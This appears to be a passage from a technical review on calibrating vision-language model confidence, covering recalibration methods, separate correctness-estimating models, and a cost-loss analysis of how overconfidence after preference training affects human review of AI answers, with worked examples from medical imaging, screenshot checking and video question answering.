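Platt scaling needs only the confidence score, so it works for both stated and sampled confidence. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow more complicated patterns but needs more data to be reliable. Platt scaling leaves resolution unchanged if its curve is strictly increasing, while isotonic regression can lower resolution by merging groups of answers that had different confidence scores.

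In the medical study by Byun and colleagues, these corrections worked far better than changes to the prompt. They fitted the corrections on part of the data and tested them on the rest. For stated confidence, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE was:

| Questions | Before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
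| Open | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

### Adding evidence that confidence lacks

Byun and colleagues then gave the correction a second input, a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination. They sample ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy, group the answers by meaning and compare the two sets. The correction becomes

$$f(c, h) = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

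where $h$ is the hallucination score and $b$ is negative.

For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open questions, the average fitted values were $a = 12.9$, $b = -0.79$ and $d = -11.3$. These values lower a stated confidence of 90% to 58% when the hallucination score is 0, and a stated confidence of 100% to 51% when the score is 2. This reverses the ranking of the two answers, which an increasing function of stated confidence alone could not do.

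SLAKE is a set of questions about medical scans. On its questions with fixed answers, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's sampled confidence was 0.607 both before and after Platt scaling, and 0.656 with the hallucination score. The last figure had a standard deviation of 0.104 across the five test splits, about twice the size of the gain, so this result alone is weak evidence that the hallucination score helps.

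The pooled results from all three medical datasets are more convincing. On open questions, the score raised AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B's sampled confidence from 0.643 to 0.750, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The average gain across eight models and both kinds of question was 5.3 percentage points. Calibration was about as good as with standard recalibration, so this method improves both the reliability term and resolution.

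On questions with fixed answers, the hallucination score helped less consistently. The difference between the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked better, raising AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.551 to 0.789. This model nearly always gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly, so sampled confidence did not reflect differences that were still present in the token probabilities.

### A separate model that estimates correctness

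Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate VLM to read a question, any image and another model's answer, and to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It needs no access to the other model's probabilities. They tested it on 1,953 answers from seven models to a mix of text and image questions:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
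| Stated by the answering model | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated, with Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated, with isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Separate model | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.094 without changing AUROC, so the whole improvement came from the reliability term. Isotonic regression raised AUROC slightly, which can happen when accuracy falls as confidence rises, because the method assigns those predictions the same confidence and so turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

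The separate model had a higher ECE than either recalibrated version but a much better Brier score. The answers were the same in every row, so the uncertainty term was too. The separate model's better Brier score must therefore come from higher resolution, which it could achieve because it used the content of the question and the answer.

### Recalibrating for new models and images

A correction fitted on one set of images can fail on another. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on clear photographs, but only 80% of its answers are correct. Recalibration lowers 95% to 80%. If the model's stated confidence is still 95% on blurred photographs, where only 60% of its answers are correct, the corrected confidence is 20 points too high.

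When Byun and colleagues fitted their method with the hallucination score on one medical dataset and tested it on the others, the choice of dataset made relatively little difference. All three datasets consist mainly of radiology images, so this result doesn't show that a correction fitted on X-rays would work on, say, photographs of skin.

Hayes and colleagues applied their separate model to answers from four open language models that had not contributed to its training data. Its ranking of answers carried over much better than its probabilities did, with AUROC still between 0.79 and 0.83 but ECE between 0.21 and 0.30.

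About 100 labelled answers from each new model were enough to correct most of the miscalibration. Averaged over the four models, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.057 with isotonic regression. These figures measure the calibration of the separate model's estimates, not of confidence reported by a VLM, and the test varied the answering model, not the kind of image. Byun and colleagues similarly found that 100 to 200 labelled medical examples gave nearly the full benefit of their method. Correcting estimates for a new kind of image would require labelled examples of that kind, since the correction can only learn error rates that appear in its data.

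## What calibration loss would cost human oversight

People often can't check every answer a VLM gives, so they check only the low-confidence ones or pass those to a second system. If preference training makes the model overconfident, more wrong answers pass unchecked. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match what happens, from their value, meaning the benefit people get from acting on them. The Brier score measures quality. Measuring value also requires knowing how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does.

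### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event such as ice on a road. Without protection, the user loses $L$ if the event happens. If the event has probability $q$, not protecting costs $qL$ on average, so the user should protect whenever $q$ exceeds $C/L$.

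For a VLM, the event is a wrong answer and the protection is a review. An answer with calibrated confidence $p$ has a chance $1-p$ of being wrong, so it is worth reviewing when

$$1 - p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose missing an error is 10 times as bad as having to do a review, and reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.1, so people should review answers with confidence below 0.9.

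In the earlier three-model example, each model gives the same 1,000 answers, 190 of them wrong. Model A reports 0.95 confidence for the 600 easy answers, which include 30 errors, and 0.60 for the 400 hard ones, which include 160. Reviewers check only the hard answers, which costs 400, and the 30 errors they miss among the easy ones cost another 300, for a total of 700. Model B reports 0.99 for the easy answers and 0.92 for the hard ones. Both values are above the threshold, so reviewers check nothing and the 190 errors cost 1,900.

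Model C's confidence is 0.97 for every answer, which also leads to a cost of 1,900 if people trust it. People who know that 19% of the answers are wrong would do better to ignore C's confidence and review everything for 1,000. Recalibration lowers B's 0.92 to 0.60, which brings the cost back to 700. It lowers C's 0.97 to 0.81, which would correctly lead people to review everything, but no adjustment to C's confidence can bring the cost below 1,000.

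### Relative economic value

Richardson compares the saving from a forecast with the largest saving possible:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{fixed}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{fixed}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

$E_{\text{fixed}}$, the cost of the better fixed policy (reviewing everything or reviewing nothing), is 1,000 here. $E_{\text{perfect}}$, the cost of reviewing only the 190 wrong answers, is 190. Model A's relative economic value is therefore $(1{,}000 - 700)/810 = 0.37$, and B's is $(1{,}000 - 1{,}900)/810 = -1.11$. C's is 0 under its best policy and −1.11 at face value. When the value is negative, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) advises users to go back to the fixed policy.

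The cost of overconfidence depends on the cost of a review. The table is based on a fixed cost of 10 for a missed error and the assumption that people take each model's confidence at face value.

| Cost of a review | Review below | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 200 | 380 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 540 | 540 | 1,900 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 700 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
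| 3 | 0.70 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

B's overconfidence does no harm when the review cost is 0.6, because the threshold of 0.94 still falls between B's two confidence values, but it nearly triples the total when the review cost is 1.

Model A never does worse than the fixed policy. In 1977, Murphy showed that perfectly calibrated probability forecasts have this advantage at every cost-loss ratio, but badly calibrated ones can lose it at some ratios. Moderately miscalibrated forecasts usually kept the advantage in the cases Murphy examined. Model B's miscalibration of 32 points in the hard group is more than moderate, but several of the medical VLMs described earlier had average gaps of about that size.

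The Brier skill score averages value over many users. Richardson notes that if users' cost-loss ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score would equal their total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. B's skill is only slightly negative, at −0.08, but its value to a user with a ratio of 0.1 is −1.11.

Ratios in practice also tend to be low. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the ratios for checking a VLM's answers are similar, review thresholds will lie between about 0.88 and 0.99. Overconfident models assign most of their answers a confidence within or above that range.

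### Reviewers who miss errors or skip checks

Human reviewers don't catch every error. If they catch a share $k$ of the errors they look at, a review prevents an average loss of $kqL$, so it is worth doing when $q$ exceeds $C/(kL)$. This is a special case of a general formula in Richardson's paper. The confidence threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.875 for reviewers who catch 80% of errors, and to 0.8 for those who catch half. Below $k = 0.25$, reviewing even A's hard group costs more than it saves.

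Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If they do this to a share $j$ of the right answers they see, and each new error also costs $L$, the threshold on the chance of error becomes

$$\frac{C + jL}{(k + j)L}$$

If reviewers skip a random half of the flagged answers, the threshold stays at 0.9 because a skipped review takes no effort. But the total for model A rises from 700 to 1,300 because reviewers now miss 80 of the errors in the hard group.

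Too many false alarms can make people skip more reviews. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's villagers, who stop responding to a shepherd boy's warnings. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of warnings that people act on equals the warning threshold. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the best threshold then rises from a probability of 0.10 to about 0.59. The assumption about people's patience is extreme, but the problem is realistic for VLMs, since 240 of the 400 answers that model A correctly flags for review are right.

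### A threshold carried over from before retraining

Suppose a company sets its review threshold at 0.9 while using model A, and preference training then turns A into B. B has the same 81% accuracy as A and ranks the answers in the same order by confidence. But the number of answers below the threshold falls from 400 to zero, and the cost rises from 700 to 1,900. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would solve the problem just as well as recalibrating B.

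The company could notice the drop in flagged answers without labelling any data. The drop alone wouldn't show whether the model had improved or become overconfident, but checking 50 random answers probably would. B's confidence implies about two errors in a sample of that size, while the true average is between nine and ten.

In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, the same confidence threshold had very different effects on two versions of one text model. When the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question was below the threshold, the system looked up documents and answered again. Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, looked up documents for 25% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 31% at 0.9. After further supervised fine-tuning, it did so for 2% and 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the original version looked up documents for 29% of questions and gained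 10.2 percentage points in accuracy, while the fine-tuned version did so for 58% and gained 18.8.

Most of that difference came from how many questions fell below the threshold. When both versions looked up about a fifth of the questions, the original gained 7.9 points and the other gained 8.3. The original therefore ranked its answers almost as well, but someone using it with a threshold of 0.7 would have looked up too few questions.

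### Escalating medical images

The medical results show when recalibration means more work for reviewers. In tests by Byun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B was 60.5% accurate, but its sampled confidence averaged 94.3%. With 20 samples per question, any confidence below 90% is at most 85%, so given that average, at most 38% of the answers can fall below 90%.

A hospital that sends a radiologist only the answers with confidence below 90% would thus accept at least 62% of all answers unchecked. Suppose the radiologist reviews 380 of 1,000 answers, and two thirds of those 380 are wrong. At the same costs as before, 1 per review and 10 per missed error, the reviews cost 380 and the 142 errors missed among the other 620 answers cost 1,420. The total is 1,800, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything.

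Recalibration would lower most confidence values to near 60%, because the original values barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The radiologist would then review almost every image, which would be the correct decision at these costs but would save little time. Safely reviewing fewer images would require more informative confidence values, like those Byun and colleagues obtained by adding a hallucination score.

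### A VLM that checks another system's screenshots

A VLM can also do the checking. Suppose an AI agent fills in forms on websites, and after each step a VLM uses a screenshot to estimate the probability that the step succeeded. If missing a mistake is 50 times as bad as having a person check a step, people should check any step with an estimate below 0.98.

If checking a screenshot costs 1 unit and missing a mistake costs 50, human review is worthwhile only when the probability that a screenshot has no mistake is below 0.98. Of 1,000 screenshots, 900 are clear and include 9 mistakes, while 100 are partly hidden by a pop-up window and include 10. A calibrated checker estimates this probability at 0.99 for the clear screenshots and 0.90 for the others. People check only the 100 partly hidden screenshots and miss 9 mistakes, for a total cost of 550. If training raises the estimates to 0.999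 and 0.985, people check nothing and miss all 19 mistakes, at a cost of 950. When mistakes are rare and expensive, an increase of less than nine percentage points can remove all human review.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the refusal benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues, in which a second copy of a model acted as a checker that could replace an answer with a refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simple prompt, the checker stopped about 207 answers to unanswerable questions, but the number of right answers to answerable questions fell by about 67. For GPT-5, the figures were 144 and 44.

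Those numbers look favourable because almost half of the questions were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, Claude's checker would stop 41 bad answers per 1,000 questions and lose 214 right ones. Counting only these two effects, it would be worth using if a bad answer did more than about five times as much harm as losing a right one.

### Selective answering

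In studies of selective answering, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and researchers plot the error rate among those answers against the share of questions answered. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model usually received 15 to 18 frames per video and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

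The last two columns below show the cost-loss model applied to these results, assuming that people check every question the vision-language model leaves unanswered, at a cost of 1 each, and catch every error.

| Threshold | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Total cost if a missed error costs 5 | Total cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 354 | 704 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 338 | 668 |
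| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 199 | 289 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 196 | 281 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 253 | 258 |

Checking all 300 questions would cost 300. If a missed error costs 5, the threshold of 0.83 saves about a third of that. If it costs 10, the best threshold is 0.92 and the saving falls to 14%. The 137 answers between those two thresholds include about 16 errors, a rate of 12%, so they are worth checking when the cost-loss ratio is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2. Choosing the best threshold therefore requires knowing the costs as well as the curve of errors against the share answered.

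Ortiz then gave the model only 6 frames per video, about a third of the original number. Average stated confidence fell by 3.3%, from 0.832 to 0.804. Calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and accuracy among the answered questions fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%. The small drop in confidence therefore doesn't establish Ortiz's conclusion that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence. With the threshold of 0.71, the model answered 53.7% of the questions instead of 63.7%, and the error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%.

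Ortiz's other tests support the conclusion better. When the model received frames from only one half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% (first half) and 78.7% (second half), while average token confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.7 percentage points to 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. With 300 questions, some of that increase could be noise.

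Asking a model to check its own answer can make selective answering more useful, though the results vary by task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a text-only study, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. On school science questions, the error rate was 36.9% when confidence was measured by average token log-probability and 27.1% when it was measured by the self-check. On questions about common misconceptions, the self-check lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but summing the log-probabilities lowered it further, to 37.5%.

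### How people respond to stated confidence

The cost-loss model assumes that people act on the confidence they see. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how people respond to it. They gave 192 participants without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one for either the whole response, each step of the argument or each word.

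| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Showing uncertainty didn't significantly change accuracy. But participants who saw it for each step clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw none, and searched the web less. Some people therefore seem to rely on displayed uncertainty instead of checking.

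Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for good calibration, and suggest the AI's overconfidence may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. Their results show how people respond to typical uncertainty scores, which may be less useful than calibrated ones.

The group that saw no uncertainty caught 48% of the wrong answers and rejected 17% of the right ones. At those rates, a review is worthwhile by the earlier formula only if the answer has at least a 42% chance of being wrong. Having these participants review model A's hard group would cost about 1,640, compared with 1,600 for leaving it unchecked. Expert reviewers would presumably do better, but even perfect calibration can't help if reviewers are no better than the model on the answers they receive.

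*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying an AI's confidence didn't improve people's decisions, because they too struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. It also describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI's answers, but whether they accepted those answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed. People who have seen a model do well might therefore keep accepting its answers after retraining has made them less reliable.

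A model's misplaced confidence can also influence people. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both effects are small, but they suggest that an overconfident model could make its reviewers slightly overconfident too.

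Explanations don't reliably correct this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy reached only 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation.

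### When ranking is enough

A loss of calibration that doesn't change how answers rank by confidence does not hurt a review team with fixed capacity. If reviewers can check 400 of every 1,000 answers, they can start with those that have the lowest confidence. Model B is then as useful as model A, because both give the hard answers the lowest confidence. Dang and colleagues make the same point about their own correction for overconfidence, which preserves the order of the answers and so doesn't change the curve of errors against the share answered.

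Problems arise when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the next 1,000 answers include 700 hard ones. If the team still checks only 400, it misses 135 errors, for a total cost of 1,750. Model A's calibrated confidence would show the team that all 700 are worth checking, and checking them would reduce the total cost to 850. Model B's confidence implies that only 27 errors remain among the unchecked answers, so the team would have no reason to ask for more reviewers. Ranking also requires a batch of answers, so the team needs a threshold when answers arrive one at a time and someone must act on each immediately.

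### Oversight that doesn't use the model's confidence

A sensible overseer wouldn't rely only on a model's reports about itself. One alternative is *SIEVES* (2026), which trains a separate selector to score the visual evidence for each answer. The selector gives higher scores to answers with strong, relevant evidence and uses the scores to decide which answers to accept.

Using a separate checker to score answers reduces the harm if preference training distorts the model's own confidence, but it doesn't remove the need for calibration. Someone still has to choose the score below which people check an answer, and the best choice can change when the answering model changes. The checker that Hayes and colleagues trained kept most of its ability to rank answers from new models, but its probabilities became badly calibrated.

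Checking answers at random, regardless of score, is an inefficient way to find errors, but it provides labelled answers from the whole range of confidence. A team that checks only low-confidence answers can't tell from those checks whether the model's high-confidence answers have become less accurate.

### Subgroups and rare, severe errors

Good average calibration can hide a group of answers that need checking. Suppose a model reports 0.95 confidence for 1,000 answers about street photographs. It is right on 97% of 900 daytime photographs and 77% of 100 night-time ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 95%, and its ECE is zero. If people check only answers with confidence below 0.9, they check none of these, and the 50 errors cost 500. Checking only the night-time photographs would lower the total to 370.

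This is a good reason to measure calibration separately for each important group, though small groups give uncertain results. With 100 night-time answers, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about four percentage points, which is still precise enough to reveal an 18-point gap.

Errors can differ in severity, so a single confidence threshold for checking all answers would be wrong even for a perfectly calibrated model. If missing one kind of error is 100 times as bad as having to check an answer, people should check the relevant answers whenever confidence is below 0.99. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9.

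Minimizing the average loss may also be the wrong goal for someone who couldn't withstand one very bad month. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers 30 daily forecasts of an event that happens on average once in 30 days, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average total loss is lowest when the user protects on 8% of the days without an event. To minimize the level that total losses only rarely exceed, the user should protect on 23% of those days. On Stephenson's curve, this raises the share of events caught from about 47% to 75%. Stephenson assumes that events are independent and notes that dependence between them generally makes the total loss more variable, so that variability affects extreme losses even more. A VLM that misreads a certain kind of image may repeat the mistake many times, which gives people who fear large losses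 an extra reason to check more answers. They still need to know how likely each answer is to be wrong so they can choose which ones to check.

### What to report before and after preference training

Xie and colleagues recommend monitoring AUROC and ECE throughout training. Developers should add enough detail for users to work out their own costs. If preference training turned model A into model B, for example, a useful report would include these figures:

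| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-confidence answers | 400 at 0.60, 240 right | 400 at 0.92, 240 right |
| Higher-confidence answers | 600 at 0.95, 570 right | 600 at 0.99, 570 right |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +0.152 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.166 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Answers below 0.9 | 400 | 0 |
| Errors at or above 0.9 | 30 | 190 |

The first two rows are the most useful because anyone can combine them with their own cost-loss ratio to choose a threshold. A real model would need more bins, especially above 0.9, where most review thresholds probably fall. The signed gap shows that the model became overconfident, and the unchanged AUROC suggests that recalibration can correct this. Both columns should use the same questions and the same kind of confidence, and the first should come from the checkpoint where preference training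 began.

Developers should repeat the measurements on degraded images, for example with blur, hidden objects or fewer video frames. They need to report accuracy as well as confidence, because some degradation barely affects accuracy. When Ortiz compressed the video frames heavily, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 24.2%, so a calibrated model's confidence should hardly have changed. If blur lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, average confidence should fall by about 20 points too. If confidence fell less after preference training than before it, the training would have made confidence less responsive to the loss of visual information.
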